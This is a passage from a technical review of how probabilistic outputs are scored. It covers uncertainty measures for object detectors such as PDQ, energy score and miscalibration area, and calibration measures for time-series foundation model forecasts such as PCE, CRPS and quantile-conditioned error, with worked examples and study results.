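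DETR and RetinaNet learned wide distributions for accurate and inaccurate boxes alike when trained with NLL. Harakeh and Waslander attribute this to the boxes used in training. DETR learns from many boxes that barely overlap their object, and NLL penalises these heavily unless the variance is large. Faster R-CNN learns from few such boxes and did not have this problem. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only three detectors.

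NLL is still a proper score, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training with either score should recover the true distribution. In practice, NLL also failed to expose the problem in testing. On altered images, the NLL-trained DETR had a better NLL for its correct boxes than the version trained with the energy score, but a much worse energy score. The energy score, in turn, can miss overly narrow distributions. Detectors trained with a third method, which matched the predicted variance directly to the squared error, had this problem and a much worse NLL, but about the same energy score. Harakeh and Waslander therefore recommend reporting both scores.

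They also found that the wide distributions suited badly placed boxes, those with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. They still prefer training with the energy score because correct boxes were at least twice as common as badly placed ones.

### Probability-based detection quality

*Probabilistic Object Detection* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) had earlier proposed probability-based detection quality (PDQ), a single score that accounts for position, class, missed objects and false detections. PDQ represents a box by Gaussian distributions for its top-left and bottom-right corners, and uses them to calculate the probability P that each pixel lies inside the box.

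Spatial quality compares these probabilities with the true object:

Q_S = exp(−(L_FG + L_BG))

The foreground loss L_FG is the average of −ln P over the object's pixels. The background loss L_BG is the sum of −ln(1 − P) over pixels outside the true box, divided by the number of object pixels. Label quality Q_L is the probability the detector gave the true class. The score for one detection and one object is the geometric mean, √(Q_S × Q_L), so a very low value of either Q_S or Q_L lowers the whole score.

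An algorithm then pairs detections with objects, at most one to one, so that the total of these scores is as high as possible. Pairs with a score above zero count as true positives, and

PDQ = sum of pair scores / (true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Suppose a pedestrian fills a box of 10 by 10 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but two pixels too far right. The detector's box misses 20 pixels of the pedestrian and covers 20 pixels of background. The label probability is 0.9. An ordinary detector gives no variances, so Hall and colleagues set P to 1 − 10⁻¹⁴ inside its box and 10⁻¹⁴ outside. Each loss is then 0.2 × 32.2 = 6.4, spatial quality is 0.0000025, and the pair scores 0.0015.

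Suppose a second detector returns the same box but is unsure about the left and right edges. To keep the arithmetic simple, let P be 0.5 for the 40 disputed pixels and correct everywhere else. Both losses fall to 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.14, spatial quality rises to 0.76, and the pair scores 0.83. If the detector were instead unsure about the top and bottom edges, which are in the right place, the score would stay near zero. Average precision is the same in every case, because the IoU is always 0.67 and average precision doesn't use the variances.

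The table shows the effect on real detectors tested on COCO. Hall and colleagues estimated variances for Faster R-CNN from the overlapping boxes it normally discards, and for SSD from 20 runs with dropout.

| Detector | Score cut-off | mAP | PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.5 | 37.4 | 11.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.05 | 39.0 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN with variances | 0.5 | 35.5 | 28.4 |
| SSD | 0.5 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
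| SSD with dropout | 0.5 | 15.8 | 12.8 |
| SSD with dropout | 0.05 | 19.5 | 1.3 |

Adding variances to the predicted boxes raised PDQ greatly but hardly changed mAP. Part of the PDQ gain comes from scoring ordinary detectors as if their box edges were almost perfectly certain. Giving every box the same moderate variance would have been a fairer baseline.

### Objections to PDQ

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.05 raised the mAP of SSD with dropout but cut its PDQ by nine tenths, because false positives rose from 2,165 to 461,074. Hall and colleagues defend penalizing these false positives because PDQ is meant to evaluate the output a deployed system would act on. But a background box with a score of 0.02 lowers PDQ as much as one with a score of 0.99, so PDQ doesn't reward a detector for marking a box as doubtful. The cut-off can also change which detector ranks higher, as SSD with dropout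 beats ordinary Faster R-CNN at 0.5 but loses to it at 0.05.

PDQ also requires a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to each object. Where a dataset has only boxes, Hall and colleagues count every pixel in the box as part of the object. This barely changes the score in the pedestrian example. If the person's outline fills only 60 of the 100 pixels, and five of those are in the missed strip, the second detector scores 0.82 with a mask instead of 0.83. The choice matters more for irregular shapes. Hall and colleagues show a detection of an aeroplane that passes the 0.5 IoU threshold but covers only 16% of the plane's pixels. Scores computed with masks are therefore not comparable to scores computed with boxes.

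Harakeh and Waslander's main objection is that PDQ isn't a proper score. They compared boxes with the same variance. Spatial quality was higher for a box 15 pixels too small on every side (51.9%) than for one 14 pixels too large (50.0%), although NLL and the energy score were both better for the second. This shows a bias towards small boxes, but it doesn't prove that PDQ is improper, because two proper scores can also rank predictions differently on a single outcome. In a simulation by Hall and colleagues, PDQ was in fact highest when the stated variance matched the true one.

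Label quality proves more clearly that overstating confidence can raise the PDQ score, as it does with question-answer trust. Suppose there are two classes and a detector's label is right 90% of the time. With spatial quality fixed, the label's average contribution is 0.9√0.9 + 0.1√0.1 = 0.885 if the detector states 0.9, and 0.905 if it states 0.99. According to Harakeh and Waslander, entrants in *The Probabilistic Object Detection Challenge* (2019), which used PDQ, scored higher by replacing the class probabilities with complete certainty. One entry, *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019), states that its score-raising adjustments don't solve the underlying problem.

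Hess, Petersson and Svensson (2022), in *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction*, also criticise Harakeh and Waslander's approach, because it matches boxes to objects by IoU and ignores the variances. They compute one likelihood for the whole set of objects in an image. Each detection has a probability r that its object exists, a class distribution and a position distribution. The likelihood sums over all the ways of pairing detections with objects, though in practice they include only the most likely pairings. A detection without an object contributes a factor of 1 − r, so 98 background boxes with r = 0.02 together add 1.98 to the NLL, less than the 2.30 added by a single one with r = 0.9. This fixes PDQ's problem with low-score boxes and requires no cut-off.

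### Three-dimensional detection for driving

Detectors for self-driving cars predict boxes in metres, with a direction and often a speed. PDQ works on image pixels, and *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) found no straightforward way to extend it to three dimensions. Recent evaluations use other measures, but there is no standard set.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, built a benchmark on nuScenes, a collection of city driving scenes. Their main measure of position uncertainty is the miscalibration area (MCA). For every level p from 0 to 1, it compares p with the share of true values inside the central interval that should contain a share p of them:

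MCA = ∫₀¹ |observed share at level p − p| dp

If only 60% of true positions fall inside the 80% intervals, the gap at that level is 0.2. The table gives the MCA for the centre of the box, in percent, for one detector that uses cameras and one that uses lidar (laser distance measurements). The corrupted data simulate problems such as snow and sensor faults.

| Source of the variance | Camera | Lidar | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, corrupted |
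|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 35.9 | 31.6 | – | – |
| Ensemble | 28.9 | 23.1 | – | – |
| Predicted, trained with likelihood | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Predicted, trained with energy score | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| Calculated from class and distance only | 2.4 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| Likelihood, recalibrated for each class | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Likelihood, recalibrated and adjusted for familiarity | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

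Training with the energy score worked better for lidar but worse for cameras, so Harakeh and Waslander's advice on training doesn't apply to every detector. Recalibration helped more than the choice of training loss. The method in the last row also raises or lowers each variance according to how closely the object resembles those in the training data, which helped most on corrupted lidar data.

Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the poor results of dropout and ensembles to grouping, because nuScenes contains rows of traffic cones and barriers whose boxes merge easily. But merging neighbouring boxes should make the variances too large, and most were too small. The model versions probably also predicted the same wrong position too often.

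MCA's main weakness is that it tests whether variances are right on average, not whether they distinguish accurate boxes from inaccurate ones. The row for class and distance shows this. The rule gives every car at 30 metres the same variance, whether it is in plain view or half hidden, yet for the camera detector it scores better than the variances predicted for each box. The benchmark's second measure, which tests all three centre coordinates together, also favours the distance rule for cameras, though not for lidar. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) reports that predicted uncertainty and actual error both tend to grow with distance on KITTI, but this is only weak evidence of useful uncertainty, because a rule based on class and distance could produce the same pattern.

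Other evaluations test whether uncertainty identifies inaccurate boxes. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates variances for the boxes of a trained lidar detector by slightly changing the detector's parameters ten times and measuring how each box changes. A box counts as uncertain if its total variance is above the average. The method marked 40% of the inaccurate boxes as uncertain, against 9% for dropout. But the paper's figures imply that it also marked about 36% of the accurate boxes, so at this threshold the mark barely separates the two groups. The paper reports better results than dropout across a range of thresholds. The total also adds variances for position, size, angle and speed, which have different units, so a box can count as uncertain because of the variance in its speed alone.

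The netidee report found that uncertainty from dropout or an ensemble was worse at separating correct detections from incorrect ones than one minus the detection score. This doesn't show which method best predicts how far off a box's edge is.

MCA is easy to interpret and works well for checking recalibration, but a team choosing between detectors should also report the energy score and NLL. Both reflect how well each variance fits its own box. A rule that sets variance from distance alone, for example, can't adjust it for a half-hidden car.

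## Scoring forecasts that are probability distributions

An object detector can give a box one number for whether the object exists and a distribution for where it is, but a forecast of tomorrow's peak electricity demand is only a distribution. The forecast doesn't single out one value as the answer, so it has no single confidence score. The spread of the distribution shows how sure the forecaster is, and a tester has to compare the whole distribution with the one value that occurs.

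### Quantiles, intervals and coverage

The cumulative distribution function F gives, for every value y, the probability that the outcome will be at most y. A quantile is the value at which F reaches a given probability, such as 0.9 for the 0.9-quantile. Two quantiles bound a prediction interval. If the 0.1-quantile is 950 megawatts and the 0.9-quantile is 1,050, the range between them is a central 80% interval. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals, should then be about 80%.

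The closest equivalent of ECE is the probabilistic calibration error (PCE). It compares several quantile levels q, usually 0.1 to 0.9, with what happened:

PCE = average over levels of |share of outcomes at or below the q-quantile − q|

PCE is 0 for perfect calibration and 0.5 if every outcome falls on the same side of all the quantiles.

Coverage is misleading when one exact value is very likely. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of solar power at night, when the output is zero and a perfect forecaster sets every quantile to zero. All outcomes are then at or below the 0.1-quantile, instead of 10% of them, so the perfect forecast looks badly calibrated.

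### Four ways to express a distribution

A time-series foundation model learns from a large collection of series and then forecasts new ones without further training. The 2026 paper sorts these models by how they express uncertainty.

Lag-Llama predicts the parameters of a Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails. The distribution's formula gives a density for every value, including extreme ones, so a tester can compute any score. But the curve has only one peak, so it fits poorly if demand will be either low or high depending on whether a factory opens. Lag-Llama also feeds its predictions back in to forecast later steps, so a tester has to estimate the distributions for those steps from samples.

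Chronos-T5 divides the range of values into 4,096 bins and predicts a probability for each, much as a language model does for tokens. The distribution can have any shape, but its quantiles can't be more precise than the bin width, and the model can't represent values beyond the outermost bins.

Chronos-2 predicts a fixed set of quantiles directly, which makes them easy to test. However, it does not provide a density between them or any information about the tails beyond the lowest and highest quantiles.

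Sundial generates many possible futures, called sample paths, and the tester estimates the distribution at each step by counting how many paths fall below each value. Paths also show how one step relates to the next, which separate distributions for each step do not. Estimates of extreme quantiles are noisy, because the 0.99-quantile of 100 paths depends on the highest one or two values.

To compare 14 models, the 2026 paper reduced all their forecasts to nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9. Sundial did worst, with 80% intervals that contained only 40% of the outcomes. It was the only model in the test that samples whole paths in this way, so the result doesn't show that the output type is the cause. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of output type more directly, by keeping the main networks of five models fixed and training new output layers for them. Quantiles,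 a Student's t distribution and a mixture of several distributions were about equally well calibrated. A plain Gaussian gave intervals that were too wide and usually had a higher calibration error. The study didn't include bins or generated paths.

### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome is the value of F at that outcome. If demand turns out to be exactly the predicted 0.9-quantile, the PIT is 0.9. Over many calibrated forecasts, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes the histogram shapes that common faults produce. The table gives the shares for Gaussian forecasts and outcomes.

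| Forecasts | PIT below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 80% | 10% | flat |
| Half as wide as they should be | 26% | 48% | 26% | U |
| Twice as wide as they should be | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% | hump |
| Too low by one standard deviation | 1% | 60% | 39% | rises to the right |

A flat histogram doesn't prove the forecasts are good. Gneiting and colleagues simulated an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a forecaster hands each task to one of three students at random. One student's forecasts are half a standard deviation too high, another's are half a standard deviation too low, and the third's are 30% too wide. These faults cancel when the forecasts are combined, so the histogram is almost flat and the 90% intervals cover 89.5% of the outcomes.

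### Pinball loss, CRPS and the interval score

Proper scoring rules can expose such a forecaster. For a single quantile, the usual one is the pinball loss. If v is the predicted q-quantile and y is the outcome, the loss is

q × (y − v) if y is at or above v
(1 − q) × (v − y) if y is below v

Suppose the 0.9-quantile is 120. An outcome of 130 costs 0.9 × 10 = 9, and an outcome of 110 costs 0.1 × 10 = 1. Raising v slightly saves q per unit when the outcome is above it and costs 1 − q when it is below. The two effects balance when q(1 − F(v)) = (1 − q)F(v), where F is now the true distribution. This gives F(v) = q, so the best value to state is the true quantile. (Some papers, including that of Adler and colleagues, double the loss.)

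The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to the whole distribution. It is twice the average pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1. For a forecast made of sampled values, called members, an equivalent form is easier to compute:

CRPS = mean distance from members to outcome − ½ × mean distance between members

The second mean covers all ordered pairs, including each member with itself. Suppose the members are 100 and 110 and the outcome is 104. The distances to the outcome are 4 and 6, which average 5. The distances between members are 0, 10, 10 and 0, which also average 5. The CRPS is the first mean minus half the second, or 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Many benchmarks use only the nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives 2.67 here.

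A lower CRPS is better, and it has the same unit as the forecast, such as megawatts. For a single predicted value, the CRPS is the absolute error. The energy score for boxes is the same formula in several dimensions. The log score is also proper, but it requires a density, which a set of quantiles doesn't supply.

The interval score is for forecasts that consist only of an interval. At a confidence level of 1 − α, it is

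width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and the penalty factor, 2/α, is 10. The interval from 950 to 1,050 scores 100 if demand is 1,010 and 100 + 10 × 20 = 300 if demand is 1,070. An interval from 0 to 5,000, which question-answer trust rewarded for its near-certainty, scores 5,000 in both cases. The interval score is 2/α times the summed pinball losses of the two ends, so it is proper too. The factor depends on the confidence level, so scores are comparable only between intervals at the same level.

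### Equal coverage, unequal usefulness

Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and unlike calibration it doesn't depend on the outcomes. *Gneiting on calibration and sharpness* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, compares calibration to an estimator's lack of bias and sharpness to its precision.

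Suppose half of all days are days off. Demand is spread evenly between 600 and 700 megawatts on those days and between 1,000 and 1,100 megawatts on workdays. One forecaster uses the calendar, while the other gives the same long-run distribution every day.

| | Uses the calendar | Ignores the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| 80% interval, workdays | 1,010 to 1,090 | 620 to 1,080 |
| 80% interval, days off | 610 to 690 | 620 to 1,080 |
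| Coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Mean interval score | 90 | 480 |
| Mean CRPS | 16.7 | 108.3 |

Both forecasters have a flat PIT histogram and a PCE of zero. But a grid operator who relies on the second has to prepare for demand anywhere in a 460-megawatt range, most of which never occurs.

Real forecasters usually differ in both calibration and sharpness. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the north-western United States. The persistence method adds its own recent errors to the latest wind speed. The autoregressive method uses past speeds at the site, and the regime-switching method also uses measurements from two nearby towers.

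| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 89.2% | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | 90.4% | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | 88.4% | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The regime-switching method is slightly overconfident at this level, which accounts for some of its sharpness. If the errors were Gaussian, widening its intervals by about 5% would restore the coverage, and they would still be much narrower than the other methods' intervals. The CRPS combines calibration and sharpness in one score, so the tester doesn't have to decide how much miscalibration to accept for narrower intervals.

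The principle is partly a conjecture. Gneiting and colleagues hoped the sharpest calibrated forecaster would always be the ideal one, but they constructed cases where forecasts with a perfectly flat PIT histogram have a smaller average variance than the true distributions. Proper scores avoid this problem because, by definition, no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution.

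### Averaging over series of different sizes

CRPS has the same units as the series, so a plain average over several series mostly reflects the series with the largest values. Suppose two models forecast demand for a national grid and for a village. The last three columns show each CRPS divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, such as the same hour yesterday.

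| Forecaster | Grid | Village | Average | Grid, relative | Village, relative | Average, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 500 | 20 | 260 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Model B | 530 | 2 | 266 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Seasonal naive | 1,000 | 10 | 505 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Model A wins on the plain average, although it is twice as bad as the naive forecast for the village.

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 144,000 series that normalises scores in a similar way. For each dataset, it adds up the pinball losses at nine levels and divides them by the sum of the absolute outcomes, which gives the weighted quantile loss. It then divides this by the seasonal naive forecast's score. Both scores are divided by the same sum of outcomes, so that sum cancels out. Large series can still dominate within a dataset, because the losses are added before dividing. The result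 also depends on a correct baseline. The maintainers of *GIFT-Eval* corrected the seasonal naive scores in July 2025, which left most rankings unchanged.

The benchmark also ranks the models on each of its 97 combinations of dataset, time interval and forecast length, and averages the ranks. This stops one dataset from deciding the result but ignores how much better one model is than another. In the 2024 results for short forecasts, the large version of Chronos had the best relative CRPS, 0.586 against 0.602 for the large version of Moirai, but Moirai had the better average rank, 5.40 against 6.27.

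Some methods forecast only a single value, which Aksu and colleagues treated as one sample, so the forecast's CRPS equals its absolute error. Methods that do estimate uncertainty can still estimate it badly. On the *BOOM leaderboard*, a similar benchmark, the statistical method AutoETS has 16% less point error than the naive forecast but almost twice the CRPS.

### Scoring the extremes

A grid operator may care mostly about days with very high demand, but scoring forecasts only on those days would reward false alarms. A forecaster who predicted 1,500 megawatts every day would score well on the few days when demand came close to that, and the other days wouldn't count.

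Threshold-weighted scores avoid this by using every day. They build on another form of the CRPS, which adds up Brier scores over all thresholds y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{outcome ≤ y})² dy

Here 1{outcome ≤ y} is 1 if the outcome is at most y and 0 otherwise. With members of 100 and 110, F is 0.5 between the two, so each threshold in that range contributes 0.25 and the total is 2.5, as before. A threshold-weighted version multiplies each contribution by a weight. With a weight of 1 above 105 and 0 below, the score is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25.

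The weighted score is still proper, but it can't distinguish between forecasters who differ only below the threshold, so it should accompany the ordinary CRPS. The choice of weight doesn't always affect which method scores best. In the wind test, the regime-switching method had the best Brier score at every threshold, so it would rank first under any weighting.

Testers can learn little about calibration in the tails from models that predict no quantile above 0.9. Adler and colleagues measured tail calibration only at the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles, and suggest testing the 0.001- and 0.999-quantiles in future. That would require a lot of data, because outcomes should exceed a correct 0.999-quantile only once in 1,000 forecasts.

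### When a good score hides poor coverage

CRPS changes surprisingly little when a forecaster misjudges the spread. The table assumes Gaussian forecasts with the right mean.

| Stated spread, relative to the true spread | Coverage of 80% intervals | Increase in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 8% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 99% | 16% |

A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain only 48% of the outcomes gets a better CRPS than a perfectly calibrated one whose errors are 10% larger.

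Adler and colleagues found cases where a poorly calibrated model had the best average score. They compared five foundation models with ARIMA, a classical statistical method, and N-BEATS, a neural network they trained separately on each dataset. For two datasets, the table compares TiRex, one of the foundation models, with the model that had the best weighted quantile loss. Width is relative to the spread of the actual values.

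| Dataset | Model | Weighted quantile loss | PCE | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | ARIMA | 56.3 | 0.141 | 1.97 |
| Blood glucose | TiRex | 56.6 | 0.031 | 0.91 |
| Crime reports | N-BEATS | 37.8 | 0.103 | 0.55 |
| Crime reports | TiRex | 39.4 | 0.021 | 0.29 |

ARIMA was heavily underconfident on glucose. Its intervals at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% confidence contained an average of 78% of the outcomes, when they should have contained 50%. It still scored well, probably because wide intervals are an advantage during large swings in glucose. More accurate central predictions don't explain the score, because TiRex's medians were slightly closer to the outcomes.

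Adler and colleagues conclude that weighted quantile loss wrongly identifies ARIMA as the best calibrated model. This is a good reason not to read the loss as a measure of calibration, but it isn't a flaw in the loss, which is meant to combine calibration with sharpness. PCE doesn't account for sharpness, so even the forecaster who ignored the calendar had a perfect PCE.

Averages over many datasets can also hide a failure on one of them. In the 2026 comparison, Chronos-2 had a moderate average PCE of 0.064, but on daily traffic data from Seattle its 90% intervals contained only 77% of the outcomes. Isotonic regression, fitted on the earliest forecasts, raised this to 91% by moving the ends of the interval from the model's 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles to its 0.021- and 0.975-quantiles.

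## Calibration across the steps of a forecast

An hourly forecast for the next 48 hours contains 48 distributions, and a tester who pools them can miss large errors. Suppose a demand forecast covers two steps. Demand stays at or below the predicted 0.9-quantile 100% of the time at step one and 80% of the time at step two. Pooled coverage is 90%, so the quantile looks well calibrated, but coverage is off by ten percentage points at each step. An operator who sets reserves by the second step's quantile would run short twice as often as expected.

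### From pooled error to conditioned error

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, the November 2026 comparison of 14 models, separates these errors. Let c be the share of outcomes at or below the predicted q-quantile at one step. PCE then has a pooled and a step-wise version:

pooled PCE = average over levels of |average over steps of (c − q)|
step-wise PCE = average over levels and steps of |c − q|

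The worst-step PCE is the error at the step where it is largest.

A stricter measure, the quantile-conditioned calibration error (QCE), also takes the predicted value into account. When the predicted 0.9-quantile is close to 1,050 megawatts, demand should stay at or below it 90% of the time, and the same should hold when the prediction is close to 700 megawatts.

QCE = average over levels, steps and forecasts of |c for forecasts with that predicted value − q|

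Suppose that at step one the quantile covers all outcomes, whether its predicted value is high or low. At step two it covers 95% of outcomes when its predicted value is high and 65% when it is low, and each case makes up half of the forecasts.

| Error at the 0.9 level | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled PCE | (0.10 − 0.10)/2 | 0 |
| Step-wise PCE | (0.10 + 0.10)/2 | 0.10 |
| Step-wise QCE | (0.10 + 0.15)/2 | 0.125 |
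| Worst-step QCE | the larger of 0.10 and 0.15 | 0.15 |

The errors always come in this order, though some can be equal, because each one allows less cancellation than the one before. Pooling averages the signed errors, so too much coverage at one step offsets too little at another. Step-wise PCE takes the absolute value at each step before averaging across steps, but it still averages signed errors over forecasts with different predicted values. At step two, the errors of +5 and −25 points therefore average to −10, although their average size is 15. QCE prevents that cancellation too. The last inequality holds because an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

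The differences between neighbouring errors are also useful. The horizon gap is step-wise PCE minus pooled PCE, here 0.10, and measures the error that pooling hides. The conditioning gap is step-wise QCE minus step-wise PCE, here 0.025.

QCE is hard to estimate because few forecasts share the same predicted value. The 14-model study sorts the forecasts by predicted value and uses isotonic regression to fit a rising step function to their hits and misses. This method can miss cases where coverage falls as the predicted value rises. It also fits some pattern to pure noise, so the study shuffles the records of hits and misses among the series of a dataset 999 times and subtracts the average gap that remains after shuffling. The correction matters most for small datasets. In those with fewer than 50 forecasts, noise accounted for 0.043 of an average conditioning gap of 0.063.

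### The limits of relabelling

Recalibration methods such as isotonic regression usually learn one map and apply it at every step. The map relabels quantiles, so a user who asks for the 0.9-quantile might get the model's 0.95-quantile. As the model's quantile level rises from 0 to 1, coverage pooled across steps also rises from 0 to 1. If it rises without jumps, it equals 0.9 at some level, and relabelling that level as 0.9 removes the pooled error.

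The step-wise error is harder to remove, as the two-step example shows. If the forecaster switches to a higher quantile, coverage can't fall at either step, so step one stays at 100% and, at best, step two rises to exactly 90%. The errors are then 10 and 0 points, which average 5. Switching to a lower quantile might fix step one, but step two would stay at 80% or drop further, so the average error would again be at least 5 points, which is half the horizon gap.

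The same argument works for any number of steps. At each level, add up the excess coverage of the steps that cover too much and, separately, the shortfall of those that cover too little. The horizon gap is

average over levels of 2 × (smaller total) / (number of steps)

Moving to a higher quantile removes none of the excess, and moving to a lower one removes none of the shortfall. At least the smaller of the two totals remains either way, so step-wise PCE can't drop below half the original horizon gap. A separate map for each step would avoid this limit, but each map would be fitted to less data.

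Relabelling can even worsen calibration under the strictest measure. The 14-model study constructs a case in which every map that removes the pooled error raises QCE by almost 0.5.

Moirai-Small's 48-hour forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle had a pooled PCE of 0.008, close to perfect, but a step-wise PCE of 0.098. Coverage rose and fell with the time of day, with errors of up to 38 percentage points that cancelled out when pooled over the 48 hours. Isotonic regression fitted on the earliest forecasts raised the step-wise error on the later ones from 0.105 to 0.117.

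### Results for 14 foundation models

The study tested the models on 55 dataset configurations from the GIFT-Eval benchmark. On average, step-wise PCE was 40% higher than pooled PCE. The table shows results for six of the models, with the last column corrected for noise.

| Model | Pooled PCE | Step-wise PCE | Worst-step PCE | Step-wise QCE | Conditioning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.158 | 0.123 | 0.025 |
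| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.017 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.012 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.171 | 0.125 | 0.006 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.194 | 0.149 | 0.008 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.241 | 0.196 | 0.009 |

Moirai-Large had the lowest pooled and step-wise PCE of all 14 models but tied for sixth on QCE, so the choice of measure affects the ranking among the better models. Sundial, whose intervals were far too narrow, came last on every error measure in the table.

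Part of the 40% is noise. When a perfectly calibrated 0.9-quantile is tested on 50 independent forecasts, its measured coverage at each step differs from 90% by about three percentage points on average, and pooling many steps removes most of that error. But noise can't explain all of the difference. Among the model-dataset pairs that could be tested for significance, 82% had a significant horizon gap and 65% had a significant conditioning gap, while chance alone would produce about 5%.

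The conditioning gaps mostly come from forecasts that are too extreme in both directions. For air pollution, 26% of outcomes fell below Moirai-Small's 0.1-quantile when that quantile was in the highest fifth of its values, but only 2% did when it was in the lowest fifth. Someone using the forecast to prepare for pollution peaks would see far more low outcomes than the model predicts, even though the pooled error for this dataset was only 0.015. Relabelling barely changed the conditioning gap because it shifts high and low predictions alike.

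Long forecasts hide more error than short ones. Across 21 configurations with tasks of different lengths, the horizon gap grew from 0.017 for forecasts averaging 49 steps to 0.047 for those averaging 737.

### Recalibrating on the past

For the recalibration test, the study fitted isotonic regression on the earliest 20% of the forecasts in each series and measured the errors on the rest. It used the 42 configurations with at least 50 forecasts. The second column of results shows the same test with a random 20% as the fitting windows.

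| Error | Change, fitted on the earliest windows | Change, fitted on random windows |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled PCE | −37% | −67% |
| Step-wise PCE | −19% | −35% |
| Step-wise QCE | −15% | −24% |

The random split probably makes recalibration look more effective than it would be in practice, because the fitting windows are scattered among the test windows. If a July heat wave makes a model's intervals too narrow, fitting the map on some windows from that heat wave widens the intervals for the test windows from the same heat wave. A forecaster predicting July would have data only up to June. Even the 37% figure is based only partly on maps fitted to past data. In 11 of the 42 configurations, each series supplied a single window, so the study fitted the map on a random fifth of the series instead.

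The gains also varied widely between models. Relabelling removed 51% to 62% of the pooled error for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, but only 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. The first group had large errors that most steps shared, which a single map can fix. Across all models, the horizon gap grew by 24% because recalibration reduced the pooled error more than the step-wise error.

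Platt scaling performed about as well as isotonic regression at the levels used for fitting, and much better at extreme quantiles outside that range. In a test on four models, recalibration maps fitted on levels 0.1 to 0.9 were applied to the 0.01-quantile. The average coverage error was 0.077 without recalibration, 0.039 with Platt scaling and 0.103 with isotonic regression, which cannot extrapolate.

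### An earlier and kinder verdict

In October 2025, Adler and colleagues concluded that foundation models are generally well calibrated. They compared the models with ARIMA and N-BEATS on 64-step forecasts for six datasets and pooled the errors over all steps.

| Dataset | PCE of the five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 0.012 to 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
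| Shop sales, daily | 0.031 to 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 0.031 to 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate, every second | 0.048 to 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| Crime reports, daily | 0.014 to 0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Patent filings, monthly | 0.154 to 0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

The foundation models were clearly better than the baselines on the first five datasets. On patents, every model did badly, and one foundation model, YingLong, did worse than both baselines. On datasets other than patents, the foundation models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident. Adler and colleagues think this is because the models train on a quantile loss, which rewards calibration directly.

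I don't think the two studies conflict. Both tested TiRex and the base version of Chronos-Bolt and got similar numbers where they measured the same thing. TiRex's pooled PCE averages 0.056 over the six datasets in the table and 0.050 over the 55 configurations of the later study. For Chronos-Bolt, the figures are 0.058 and 0.051. The later study's conclusion is harsher mainly because it is based on step-wise and conditioned errors, and because the study covers weaker models such as Sundial and Chronos-T5, which Adler and colleagues didn't test.

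The studies also have different aims. The earlier one tests whether foundation models are better calibrated than the alternatives and finds that they mostly are. The later one has no classical baselines and measures how much error a pooled figure hides. Adler and colleagues plotted calibration error by distance into the future. It generally grew with distance for the foundation models, which fits the horizon gap in the later study, while the baselines had high errors at every distance. The foundation models would therefore probably keep their advantage in a step-by-step comparison.

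In both studies, models were less well calibrated on very long forecasts. Many models produce a limited number of steps at a time, so to forecast further they must treat their own predictions as data. Adler and colleagues compared two ways of carrying the uncertainty forward over 256 steps. Branching continues the forecast separately from each predicted quantile, while the trajectory method continues it from 100 sampled paths. Models were overconfident with both methods, more so with branching. When models produced only 16 or 32 steps per pass, the share of outcomes that fell within branching's intervals was often over 15 percentage points too low. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast all 256 steps without feeding predictions back, tended to be better calibrated.

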